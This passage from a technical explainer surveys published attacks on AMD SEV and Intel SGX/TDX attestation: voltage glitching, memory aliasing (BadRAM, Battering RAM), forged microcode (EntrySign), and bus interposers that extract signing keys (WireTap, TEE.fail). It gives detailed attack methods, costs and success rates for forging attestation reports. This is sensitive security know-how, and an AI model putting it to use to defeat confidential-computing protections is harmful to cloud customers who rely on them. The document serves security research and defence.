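AMD doesn't set the minimum firmware version for the customer. In 2019, Buhren and colleagues suggested that AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known vulnerabilities, but the service AMD describes returns a certificate for any permitted version the customer names. If the customer leaves out a number, it defaults to zero.

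## Voltage glitching of AMD's secure processor, 2021

AMD's versioned keys depend on the small program in the secure processor's permanent memory, because that program handles the root seed before any updatable firmware runs. In their 2021 paper, Buhren and colleagues took control of the secure processor by briefly lowering its supply voltage while this program was checking a key. The attack worked on all three generations of EPYC processor that supported SEV at the time: Naples (Zen 1), Rome (Zen 2) and Milan (Zen 3). The equipment cost about $42. On Milan, one successful glitch gave the attacker that chip's attestation keys for every firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

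### How the boot code comes to accept the wrong key

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and clock speed. If the voltage drops for a moment, its transistors switch more slowly, and a circuit may pass on an unfinished result. The processor may then flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or skip one. Voltage glitching, one kind of fault injection, causes such errors on purpose. Strong electromagnetic pulses and lasers can have similar effects.

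Most of these errors are useless to an attacker. If someone glitches a password check, for example, the device will usually crash, restart or lock up. The attacker needs the rare error that makes the check accept a wrong password, so he has to try many times.

The check worth attacking on AMD's secure processor happens at the start of boot. AMD's public key is stored in the motherboard's flash chip, next to the firmware it verifies. The processor's permanent boot code contains only hashes of the keys it should accept. Each time the machine starts, the boot code reads the public key from the flash chip, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hashes. If one matches, the boot code uses the key to check the signature on the secure processor's operating system, then runs that system. If none matches, it stops.

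An attacker can write his own public key to the flash chip, along with firmware signed with the matching private key. The boot code's comparison should then show that the key isn't AMD's. He lowers the voltage during the comparison, hoping to cause an error that makes the boot code accept the key. That error is enough, because the firmware's signature is valid under his key and the boot code will therefore run it.

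AMD can't fix this with an update because the boot code is permanent. The code also contains no programming mistake to correct, since the attack makes the processor carry out a correct comparison wrongly. Better firmware on the flash chip would not help either, because the attacker replaces it before it can run. The 2019 flaw was in updatable firmware, so AMD could correct the code, although it could not replace the stolen keys.

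### The experiment

A voltage regulator on the motherboard powers the processor and adjusts the voltage when the processor sends it a request. Buhren and colleagues connected a $30 microcontroller, a small programmable computer, to the wires that carry these requests and sent their own. They used a $12 programmer to rewrite the flash chip.

The researchers adapted this method from VoltPillager, an attack in which Zitai Chen and others used the regulator to cause errors in programs inside SGX enclaves. The secure processor was a more convenient target than a protected program because its boot code runs as soon as the power comes on. After a failed attempt, they could reset the chip and try again without starting a virtual machine each time. The attack also doesn't depend on what the virtual machine runs.

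The researchers could find out when the boot code checked the key without knowing how the code worked internally. They changed one bit of the key and watched the traffic between the processor and the flash chip. With the genuine key, the processor paused briefly and then went on loading firmware, but with the altered key the loading never resumed. They concluded that the check took place during the pause. They later used the same traffic to tell whether a glitch had worked.

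The best moment and depth for the voltage drop differ between processors. The researchers tried random values within a plausible range, then narrowed the range around the values that had worked. On each processor, the first success took less than six hours. They could make just over 1,100 attempts an hour, a rate limited by how often the board allowed a reset. With the final settings, they got these results:

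| Processor | Successes | Success rate | Average wait, calculated from the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Zen 1) | 36 in 18,309 attempts | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| EPYC 7272 (Zen 2) | 6 in 3,467 attempts | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| EPYC 72F3 (Zen 3) | 6 in 4,653 attempts | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

The paper gives different average waits, 13.5 minutes for Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes for Zen 3. Buhren and colleagues repeated these figures, rounded down, in their Black Hat Europe conference slides. The Zen 1 figure is half of what the paper's counts imply. These averages are rough because the two newer processors had only six successes each and the successes were unevenly spread over time. Even a twofold error would make little difference to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

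Preparing the Zen 3 machine, including finding the right settings, took under four hours. The motherboard did not officially support the Zen 3 CPU, but the CPU's secure processor started anyway. A thief may therefore need only the chip and a board that will power it, rather than a complete working server.

### Why the versioned key failed

The VCEK depends on the SVN of each firmware layer, because the chip hashes a secret 255 − SVN times. For the first updatable layer, the boot code reads the SVN from a header attached to the firmware.

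The SVN in the header is normally reliable because AMD's signature covers the header as well as the code. After a successful glitch, however, the boot code checks the signature with the attacker's key, so the attacker can set any SVN. Buhren and colleagues gave their own program an SVN of 255, the highest possible.

For that number, 255 − SVN is zero, so the boot code works directly from the root seed. Hashing the seed once gives the secret for the version just below, and hashing it with eight zero bytes in front gives the starting value for the next layer. The boot code gives the program both values, as it would for any firmware. The root seed itself stays in the boot code, but the attacker no longer needs it:

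| SVN he wants for the first layer | What he does |
|---|---|
| 255 | Uses the starting value for the next layer, which he already has |
| 254 | Uses the secret he already has |
| 11 | Hashes the SVN 254 secret 243 times |
| 10 | Hashes the SVN 254 secret 244 times |
| 0 | Hashes the SVN 254 secret 254 times |

He can do the hashing for the remaining layers himself and so compute the VCEK for any combination of versions. If the inspector raises her minimum from SVN 10 to SVN 11, he computes the key for SVN 11 on his own computer, without glitching the chip again. AMD's key service will supply the matching certificate, because the request names a genuine chip and a permitted version.

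The version numbers therefore limit the damage from firmware bugs but not from glitching. An attacker who exploits a bug in AMD's firmware gets only the secrets for that version and older ones, because he is running AMD's code under the version number AMD gave it. An attacker who glitches the boot code runs his own code and chooses its version number, so he can get the secrets for any version.

To work out how the VCEK is derived, the researchers first had to read the Milan firmware, which AMD encrypts. Even the secure processor's software can't read the chip's main decryption key, but it can use it. The researchers' program had the chip decrypt an intermediate key, which they used to decrypt the firmware. They then computed the VCEKs of their Milan chip for all possible versions, and the older CEKs of all three processors. As in 2019, they signed the title of their paper with extracted keys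 as proof.

### Modified firmware on the victim's server

An attacker who can run code on the secure processor can use it in two ways. The first is to install modified SEV firmware on the server where the victim's virtual machine runs. Buhren and colleagues did this on the Zen 2 processor, repeating their 2019 attack. The modified firmware ignores the victim's ban on debugging and decrypts the virtual machine's memory.

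The customer's checks don't reveal this, because the modified firmware is underneath the virtual machine and has no effect on its measurement.

SEV-SNP has a similar debugging function, which also relies on the firmware to enforce the customer's choice. The researchers' slides list it as vulnerable too, but their reported trial was on Zen 2, which lacks SEV-SNP. On Milan, an attacker could also have the modified firmware sign its reports with the key for whatever version the customer requires.

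The attacker needs physical access to the server and must leave the microcontroller inside. It fits in an ordinary server case, and with minor changes it could work without a second computer. When the server starts, the microcontroller repeats the glitch until it succeeds, so startup takes longer than usual. A dishonest administrator could also prepare one machine and then move the victim's virtual machine to it. Buhren and colleagues acknowledge that the need for physical access is a real obstacle in a modern data centre, which has access controls and round-the-clock surveillance.

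### A key from any chip

The other way is to extract the keys from one processor and use them against people who rely on another. The attacker can buy an EPYC chip and glitch it in his own laboratory, without physical access to the victim's server.

With the older forms of SEV, a stolen CEK lets him pose as a valid destination for a virtual machine and decrypt its exported memory, an attack the same researchers proposed in 2019. The key must come from the same generation of processor as the victim's server. The cloud company may also require its own signature on the key, but its administrators already have to obtain such signatures whenever they add a server. The researchers had published a demonstration of this migration attack by the time of their conference talk.

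In SEV-SNP, a separate virtual machine called a migration agent handles migration and receives the key to the exported memory. The customer is supposed to check the agent's measurement in an attestation report before trusting it. An attacker with a forged report could get the customer to accept a malicious agent, which would then decrypt the memory of the customer's virtual machine. The researchers describe this attack but do not report trying it.

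A simpler attack could deceive an inspector who relies on an AI verifier. The company writes its own report, containing the agreed program's measurement and her nonce, and signs it with a VCEK computed from the stolen secrets. The report must carry the identifier of the chip that supplied the key, but this will be the identifier she expects if the company has glitched the server it declared to her.

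Buhren and colleagues concluded that a valid signature no longer proved that a report came from a genuine AMD system, and that SEV's remote attestation was broken on all three generations.

### AMD's reply and the researchers' answer

AMD acknowledged the findings when the researchers reported them but gave no official statement for the paper. Carnevale's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports that AMD later told the press this was not a remote attack. Buhren replied in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that a malicious administrator could buy a processor elsewhere and use its keys on systems in the data centre, without tampering with any machine there. AMD had not responded to this point when TechRadar published it.

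AMD's objection is fair against modified firmware on the victim's server, but it does not address stolen keys. SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments* argued that the four hours of preparation greatly reduce the practical risk, but that is true only for someone who has to work unnoticed in a guarded building. Four hours would hardly hinder a thief with a chip on his own workbench, or a company preparing its own server for an inspection.

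Two years later, researchers in Berlin used the same method on AMD's consumer processors. They attacked the firmware version of the trusted platform module (TPM), which runs on AMD's secure processor and stores keys for purposes such as disk encryption. *faulTPM* (2023) describes how they extracted a secret unique to the chip and used it to defeat Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption where BitLocker relied on the TPM alone. A strong PIN still protected the disk. Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* reported that the attack worked on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips and required about $200 of parts and several hours of physical access.

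AMD told Tom's Hardware that physical attacks were "typically outside the scope of processor architecture security mitigations". It added that it was developing hardware protections to limit such attacks in future products.

### What could prevent the attack

The fixes that Buhren and colleagues propose require changes to the chip or its permanent program, so they could protect only future processors. The researchers' slides list no mitigation for existing ones.

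One defense is for the processor to monitor its supply voltage, using circuits like those often found in smartcards, and shut down when it detects a suspicious drop. The researchers think well of an Nvidia patent in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. But attackers might be able to shape some glitches to evade a particular detector.

Even if the regulator accepted only authenticated requests from the processor, an attacker could interfere with the regulator's output or replace it with his own regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would stop that, but he could still cause errors with electromagnetic pulses.

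Another option is to write the boot code so that one error is not enough to defeat it. The code could check the key twice, represent "valid" and "invalid" by numbers that differ in many bits, and keep a running count to detect skipped steps. These measures work against other kinds of fault as well as voltage drops. However, they slow the program, and it is hard to know how many are enough because nobody has a complete model of the errors a fault can produce.

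On Zen 3, one useful error took about 775 attempts on average. If a second check meant the attacker needed two independent, equally rare errors, the attack would take about 600,000 attempts on average, or 22 days of continuous trying. That would probably defeat an intruder in a data centre, but the server's owner could wait. A third independent check would raise the average to about 46 years. In practice the errors might not be independent, since a single drop in voltage could disrupt more than one check.

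The researchers' third proposal is meant to make the secrets an attacker obtains worthless, even if he gets his code to run. The boot code would derive them from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. This resembles the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body.

Only AMD's signature connects a version number to the code, so an attacker who bypasses the signature check can give his own program AMD's version number. He can't give it the hash of AMD's firmware, because the hash is computed from the code itself. If the chip's secrets depended on that hash, a program loaded by glitching the boot code would receive secrets unique to that program, and AMD would have no reason to certify the keys derived from them. This protection would require the boot code to hash the same firmware that it then runs. An attacker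 might still get the genuine secrets with a second well-placed glitch during the hashing step.

Using hashes would make updates more troublesome. Any functional change to the firmware, even one unrelated to security, would produce a new VCEK and so require a new certificate. The inspector could no longer set a minimum version, because hashes don't show which firmware is newer. She would have to maintain a list of acceptable firmware hashes instead.

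SEV-SNP would also lose its ability to sign with an older version's key after an update. A server can do this now because hashing the newer secret gives the older one. If the secrets were based on firmware hashes, the older one could not be computed from the newer one, so the server would lose the old key as soon as the new firmware started. Relying parties could then not check the server's reports until AMD published the new certificate. Buhren and colleagues still consider hashes the better choice for security, but they say they can't fully judge whether the scheme is practical without knowing what else AMD's firmware has to do.

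## False reports without a stolen key: BadRAM and EntrySign, 2024 to 2025

An attacker who extracts keys by glitching can write reports himself, but he doesn't need the keys if he can change what the secure processor signs. SEV-SNP keeps a virtual machine's measurement in the server's main memory from launch until the secure processor signs the report. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways for the server's owner to overwrite it. The resulting report has a genuine signature and the inspector's nonce, but it contains the measurement of a program that isn't running.

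### Where the measurement is kept

For each virtual machine, the secure processor keeps a guest context page in main memory, which records the measurement and whether debugging is allowed. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) explain in *RMPocalypse* that the secure processor encrypts this page with a key it creates each time the machine starts, so the host can't read it. However, the secure processor doesn't check that the encrypted data is what it last wrote.

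This lets the host replay a measurement. The host launches the agreed virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement, then launches a doctored virtual machine and overwrites its measurement with the copy. The key hasn't changed, so the secure processor decrypts the copy correctly and signs a report containing the agreed program's measurement. The doctored program requests this report and can include a hash of its own public key, so the inspector's check of that hash also succeeds.

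The reverse map table is supposed to prevent this. It records the owner of every page of memory. AMD added it in SEV-SNP because, in the previous version, a host that could not usefully alter an encrypted page could still swap two of them. A program that called its password check might then run another function that always returned "success". With the table, the processor detects that a page is in the wrong place and blocks the access. It also blocks the host from writing to pages that belong to a virtual machine or to the secure processor, including the context page.

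A server with four tebibytes of memory needs a 16-gibibyte table. That is too large to fit inside the processor, so AMD keeps the table in main memory. The table's entries for its own pages stop the host from editing it.

### BadRAM

Every memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size, which the server reads at start-up. In the BadRAM attack, researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham rewrote this chip so that the module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used addresses with more bits than the module could handle. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices* reported that the extra bits had no effect inside the module, so two addresses led to the same memory.

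Suppose a 16-gigabyte memory module reports a capacity of 32 gigabytes. Each address in the false upper half leads to the same place as the address 16 gigabytes below it, but the ownership table has a separate entry for each. If the context page is at the lower address, that address's entry blocks the host from writing there. The entry for the upper address may mark it as free memory belonging to the host. If so, the host can change the context page by writing to the upper address.

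*When Memory Lies*, a talk on BadRAM, says the attack could corrupt or replay the encrypted memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, says BadRAM also forged attestation reports. An attacker can therefore falsify the report itself, as well as break isolation after a true report.

The researchers describe their equipment as low-cost, and the attack works on common DDR4 and DDR5 modules. An attacker normally needs physical access to the module. But if the manufacturer left the module's chip unlocked, someone with full control of the operating system can rewrite the chip's contents without touching the hardware.

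AMD announced its fix on 10 December 2024 in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. It recommended memory modules that lock the chip and released firmware for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors that searches for aliases when the machine starts. One bit in the attestation report shows that the search has finished since the last reset and found no aliases. AMD also raised the SVN of the SEV firmware.

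The inspector has to check both the SVN, which shows that the firmware can report on the search, and the bit, which shows that the search found nothing. If a company installs the new firmware but keeps an altered module, its reports will have the new SVN without the bit. If it returns to the old firmware, its reports will have an SVN below her minimum.

AMD says the same bit also indicates the December 2025 updates against the secure-processor flaws. A machine with only the 2024 repair may set it too, so the inspector needs a recent minimum SVN to tell which repair the machine has. The search for aliases also runs only at start-up, so it misses those that Battering RAM, BadRAM's successor, creates later.

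### EntrySign

EntrySign needs no physical access. AMD signs its microcode updates, and a loader in the processor's permanent memory checks the signature before accepting an update. Google researchers found that the loader used an unsuitable function in this check, so anyone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode.

A signature normally covers a hash of the update, not the update itself. This is safe only if nobody can construct a different update with the same hash. In place of a hash function, AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use such a code to detect changes made by anyone who lacks the key. It goes through the message block by block:

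new state = E(key, old state XOR block)

E is AES encryption, and XOR combines two strings of bits so that a second XOR with one of them recovers the other. The result is the last state with a small adjustment. Someone who knows the key can also run E backwards. They can therefore write any update, leave room for one filler block, and calculate the filler that gives their update the same result as a genuine AMD update. The signature on the genuine update is then valid for theirs too.

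CMAC was a poor choice even with a well-guarded key, because every processor needs the key to check updates, and a processor's owner might extract it. TechSpot reported that since Zen 1 AMD had used an example key published in documents from NIST, the American standards institute, so nobody had to extract it.

Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), AMD had a fix on 17 December, and the two companies waited until 3 February 2025 to announce the flaw so that customers could install the fix first. Google's advisory, which Openwall (2025) reproduced, included a demonstration for a Milan server processor and a Ryzen chip. The demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but marked the number as invalid so that properly written software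 would not use it.

AMD at first listed the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations as affected and added Zen 5 in April 2025. It warned that malicious microcode on any of them could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of confidential VMs. Both the virtual machine's own instructions and some of the limits on the host depend on microcode. Schlüter and Shinde note, for example, that AMD uses microcode to check instructions that change the ownership table.

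The weakness AMD's bulletin describes would be enough to deceive the inspector, although the bulletin does not describe a forged report. The company could launch the agreed program, obtain a true report, and then alter the program before it examines anything. Microcode runs on the main cores, not on the secure processor. Hostile microcode might let the host write to the context page and replay a measurement, as in BadRAM, but this is an inference, not a published result.

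The repair is new microcode that rejects forged updates. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the operating system can't fully deliver it, because the faulty check happens at an early hardware level, so owners need a BIOS update from the server maker. For Milan and fourth-generation EPYC (Genoa) processors, AMD also raised the SVN of the SEV firmware so that a virtual machine could confirm the repair from its attestation report. AMD's bulletin does not explain how the secure processor establishes that the main cores are running the repaired microcode, so the relying party has to trust AMD on that point.

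The older Naples and Rome servers received new microcode as well, but without versioned keys their customers can't confirm that the host installed it.

### RMPocalypse and Fabricked

The ownership table can protect itself only once it contains the right entries. RMPocalypse attacks it while the secure processor is still writing them. According to AMD's published firmware code, two barriers should keep the main cores away from the table during set-up, one at the cores and one at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich had a program continuously write a value to the table during set-up, and they found that value there afterwards.

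They first suspected that the secure processor and the main cores were accessing different copies of the memory, but their tests suggested otherwise. When the program bypassed the caches, its writes failed, so the barrier at the memory controller worked. They concluded that no barrier was active at the cores. A core could therefore put an altered entry in its own cache during set-up. Once the secure processor removed the barrier at the memory controller, the cached entry reached main memory and replaced the genuine one.

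Changing one entry is enough to compromise the whole table, because the table contains an entry that protects the page it is stored on. Once the host changes that entry, it can rewrite the entries around it and then the rest of the table. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access. The researchers confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

The researchers replayed a measurement, so that a virtual machine with a malicious image received the report of a benign one. They also turned on debugging in virtual machines that had already passed attestation. Because the debugging setting is encrypted, they could only scramble the block that contained it, and each attempt had an even chance of changing the setting. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. In this second attack, the report was true when the secure processor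 signed it, and the host broke the isolation afterwards.

AMD reproduced the attack and attributed it to a race condition, according to *Security Center*, the server maker MiTAC Computing's list of security notices. AMD released fixes, and the flaw became public in October 2025.

Fabricked corrupts the same table by diverting the secure processor's writes. An EPYC processor is made of several smaller chips, and an interconnect called Infinity Fabric routes requests among these chips, the memory and other devices. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some routing rules and then signals the secure processor to lock them. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, yet the secure processor did not check that the rules were locked.

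Schlüter and colleagues removed the locking request from their motherboard's firmware. During set-up, their hypervisor then misrouted the secure processor's writes so that they were lost. Set-up finished normally, but the table still contained whatever the host had put there. As a control, they launched an altered image without interfering, and its measurement differed from the original's. When they replayed the original measurement, the altered image's report matched every time. They could also enable debugging after attestation, which took an average of 1.97 attempts over 1,006 trials.

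The researchers tested only Zen 5 because they had no suitable motherboard for the older generations, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also lists fixed firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. Some motherboards accept only start-up firmware signed by their maker. This would hinder an ordinary buyer, but hardly a cloud company that has its own boards made or a developer that can choose a board without this restriction, as the researchers did.

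Related attacks have followed. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes one in which the hypervisor changes the addresses of devices inside the processor, such as the power controller, which makes the secure processor write values the attacker has chosen.

### Telling a patched host from an unpatched one

AMD's bulletins give the lowest SVN of the SEV firmware at which a machine has each repair. AMD writes these numbers in hexadecimal, and the table converts them to decimal:

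| Attack | Milan (Zen 3) | Genoa (Zen 4) | Turin (Zen 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 23, with the alias bit set | 22, with the alias bit set | Not listed as affected |
| EntrySign | 24 | 23 | Fixed firmware, but no SVN given |
| Fabricked | 29 | 28 | 5 |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025) identifies releases of AMD's platform firmware for Milan and Turin that fix RMPocalypse. The fixes for Fabricked came in later releases of the same firmware, so requiring the SVNs in the last row should also exclude machines vulnerable to RMPocalypse.

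Raising the minimum works here because the attacker never had a key. He had a secure processor that would sign a false measurement only while its machine was vulnerable. The root seed is still secret, so the update gives the machine a new attestation key that the old firmware can't compute. False reports made with the old firmware therefore fail the inspector's minimum. Any false reports the company saved before the update also contain an old nonce.

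The inspector therefore doesn't need to find out which machines were attacked, and AMD doesn't need to replace any chips. But the update doesn't make earlier verdicts reliable, so she has to have the verifier run again afterward. A company that ran a doctored verifier last month could still produce a true report after patching the server today.

None of this holds for a company that has extracted its chip's root seed, as Shen and Qin did on Milan.

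An inspector may also learn of a flaw later than the attacker does. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies must hear of it before their customers to install the fixes, although the cloud companies may be the attackers. AMD released the Fabricked fixes for its server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026) dates the public record to 16 April 2026. An inspector who waited for a public warning would have kept accepting vulnerable machines for those four months. She could have avoided this by requiring each new SVN soon after its release, without waiting to learn what it fixed.

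That policy does not help until a complete fix exists. The Hacker News (2026) reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP from ETH Zurich, Mior and Skyfall. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

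## Attestation keys read from the memory bus, 2025: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

AMD could fix BadRAM and the attacks that followed it with new firmware or microcode. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit weaknesses in the memory encryption itself, which is built into the processor's circuitry. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and worked out keys that attestation reports depend on. Battering RAM redirected the traffic instead. All three attacks need physical access to a server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000.

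### Why the same data looks the same twice

A server's memory modules are outside the processor, so someone with access to the motherboard can record the signals that pass between the two. Data from a TEE crosses this gap in encrypted form. Intel and AMD servers use AES-XTS, a method that, according to *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), cryptographers originally designed for storage devices. It encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes:

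ciphertext = E(key, address, contents)

Because the encryption formula includes the memory address, the same data gives different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so as long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address while an observer records the traffic:

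| Write | Ciphertext | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9F3A... | Nothing yet |
| Second | C71E... | The answer has changed |
| Third | 9F3A... | The answer is the same as the first |

If an observer on the memory bus learns that the first answer was "yes", he also knows the third, without the encryption key. He can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents for that address. A thief who steals a disk usually sees only one version of each block, but the observer can watch an address for as long as he likes.

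An attacker who controls the operating system may even be able to choose what goes into the dictionary. Johnson and colleagues note that the processor encrypts all SGX enclaves with the same key. The attacker could therefore run his own enclave at the address he is targeting, write known values there and record the ciphertexts.

The dictionary is useful only for data with few possible values. A block of 16 random bytes can hold any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so the attacker would almost never have the right entry. A private key is also random, so the attacker can't look it up and has to find a calculation in which the program handles a secret in small pieces.

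### What the first SGX did differently

The original SGX, on chips for personal computers, gave each 64-byte block of protected memory a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes the encryption this way:

ciphertext = contents XOR AES(address, version)

The same contents therefore looked different each time. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes how researchers spied on the memory bus of such a machine. They could see only which addresses an enclave used and could not recognise the data.

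The version numbers also had to be kept in main memory, where an attacker could have restored an old number together with the old data. SGX prevented this with its tree of checks, whose top stayed inside the chip. But a 64-bit number for every 64-byte block takes up an eighth as much memory as the data, and the tree takes up more.

Each level added to the tree multiplied the memory it could protect by eight, according to Johnson and colleagues. Server SGX raised the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. The old design would have needed four more levels, or about 2,000 times as much on-chip storage for the top of the tree.

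Intel dropped both the version numbers and the tree, so the only delay left on each memory access was a small one for encryption. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a different server design, does not reflect the resulting loss of protection and still lists probing of the memory bus among the attacks that server SGX prevents.

### From one signature to the signing key

Intel's attestation keys use a common signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number k and must never use it again. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes r from k in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, and then computes s:

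s = (z + r × d) / k modulo n

Here z is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and n is a fixed public number. "Modulo n" means only the remainder after dividing by n matters, and division is defined to work on remainders too.

Anyone who receives the signature knows r, s, z and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, and every possible k gives a private key that fits. If k leaks, however, the equation can be solved for d:

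d = (s × k − z) / r modulo n

If n = 23, z = 7, r = 5 and s = 13, an attacker who learns that k = 4 can calculate the private key d as (13 × 4 − 7) / 5 = 45 / 5 = 9. Putting 9 back into the first equation gives (7 + 5 × 9) / 4 = 52 / 4 = 13, which is the published s. A wrong guess of k = 5 gives d = 7, which also fits the equation. The attacker could test each guess against the signer's public key, but a real n has 78 digits, so there are far too many guesses to try.

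One signature is therefore enough once k is known. The signer's program leaks k while computing r because it processes k a few bits at a time. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the program first builds a table of intermediate results, then fetches the entry that corresponds to each group of bits. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups.

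There were only sixteen possible values, so the researchers could build a dictionary of the encrypted form of each table entry. They then used it to identify the entry that the program used at each step. Each match gave them a few bits of k, and together the matches gave them all of k.

### WireTap

WireTap, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The researchers built a passive interposer, which reads traffic without altering it, from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and placed it between the processor and a memory module. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they slowed the memory traffic so they could record it, and flushed the cache to gain control over the enclave.

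Within 45 minutes, WireTap extracted the key that a machine with fully trusted status used to sign its DCAP quotes. In 2020, van Schaik and Genkin, two of the researchers behind SGAxe, needed a processor flaw to get such a key, and Intel later patched that flaw. WireTap needs no such flaw, and a passive interposer changes nothing in memory, so the processor has no altered data to detect.

The researchers then tried the key on blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid SGX quote. On Phala and Secret Network, they used forged quotes to obtain encryption keys that could decrypt the private data of programs across each network. On Crust, where machines earn money for storing files, they showed that an attacker could use a modified enclave to fake proof of storage.

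*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that Intel's own verification library accepted the forged quotes. On Secret Network, the researchers used a forged quote to join a test network and received the consensus seed, the secret that van Schaik and colleagues had already extracted in 2022.

### Battering RAM

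Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an active interposer for DDR4 memory that can change the addresses the processor sends to the module. KU Leuven puts its cost at less than 50 euros. While the server starts, the interposer passes everything on unchanged. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer starts redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

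This creates the same kind of alias as in BadRAM, but only after the machine has finished checking for aliases. Intel's engineers had anticipated part of the problem, so server SGX marks protected data in spare bits of the memory module. The processor can then detect when ordinary software has overwritten an enclave's data through an alias. The mark doesn't reveal an alias between two addresses in SGX memory, because the data carries the right mark either way. Johnson and colleagues wrote that no added hardware could detect such an alias while the machine is running, so Intel's firmware checks for them once, at start-up.

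They also warned that a malicious enclave could use an alias to reach another enclave's memory. Since all enclaves share an encryption key, the processor would decrypt the victim's data for the attacker. An interposer can therefore give the attacker readable data without learning the key.

SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different key, so an attacker cannot simply use an alias to decrypt the victim's memory. The attacker can still corrupt that memory or replay an old encrypted value, such as a measurement, as in BadRAM. A DDR4 server with the interposer could therefore run AMD's latest firmware and produce an attestation report with the alias bit set but a false measurement.

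### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TDX servers and AMD's Zen 5 processors use DDR5, the faster successor to DDR4. Less than a month after WireTap became public, most of its team published TEE.fail, the first such attack on DDR5.

Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000. They soldered their interposer with simple irons and tweezers, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, which capture electrical signals and are cheap second-hand. Makers of TEE applications had often argued that physical attacks needed a specialised laboratory, and earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching the memory bus cost about $170,000.

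The researchers attacked a fifth-generation Xeon server. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, but the interposer could watch only part of one module's traffic. The researchers controlled the operating system, which decides where an enclave's data goes in memory, so they placed the data they wanted on the module they were watching. They also forced the processor to fetch that data from memory instead of the cache, and paused the enclave at the right moments. Intel's design assumes that a hostile operating system can do all this, so the interposer was the only new capability.

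The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the Intel enclave that holds the PCK. The PCK is one step higher in the chain than the quote-signing key stolen in WireTap, and it serves both SGX and TDX. They recovered it by observing a single signing operation, which took about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer's review. With the PCK, they could make up an attestation key, certify it themselves and sign SGX or TDX quotes on any computer, without Intel's quoting enclave.

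To prove it, the researchers forged a TDX quote with measurements that no real virtual machine could have produced. It passed Intel's standard verification with the status UpToDate. An inspector who compared the measurements with the values she expected would have rejected that quote, but the researchers could just as easily have forged one containing those values. Refusing outdated machines would not have helped her either, since the key came from a machine with every available patch.

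A TCB recovery would not solve the problem either. Intel could raise the SVN and certify a new PCK, but the server's owner could read the new key from the memory bus in the same way.

### Signing keys from AMD's confidential VMs

The researchers also attacked SEV-SNP on a Zen 5 processor, with a narrower result. Earlier attackers had used a malicious hypervisor to read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and look for repeated ciphertexts. Zen 5's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the bus.

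With Ciphertext Hiding turned on, the researchers extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time, meaning that its running time and the memory addresses it uses don't depend on the secret. This protects the key from an attacker who measures running time, but not from one who can recognise the values the code processes.

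These keys belong to the program in the virtual machine. They are not the VCEK, the key AMD's secure processor uses to sign attestation reports, and the researchers did not forge an AMD report. Shen and Qin make the same distinction in their summary of TEE.fail, where they list extraction of the certification key for Intel only.

Even when the report is genuine, a host that has read the program's private key from the bus can sign anything in the program's name, and the public key will still match the hash in the report.

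### BuilderNet and Secret Network

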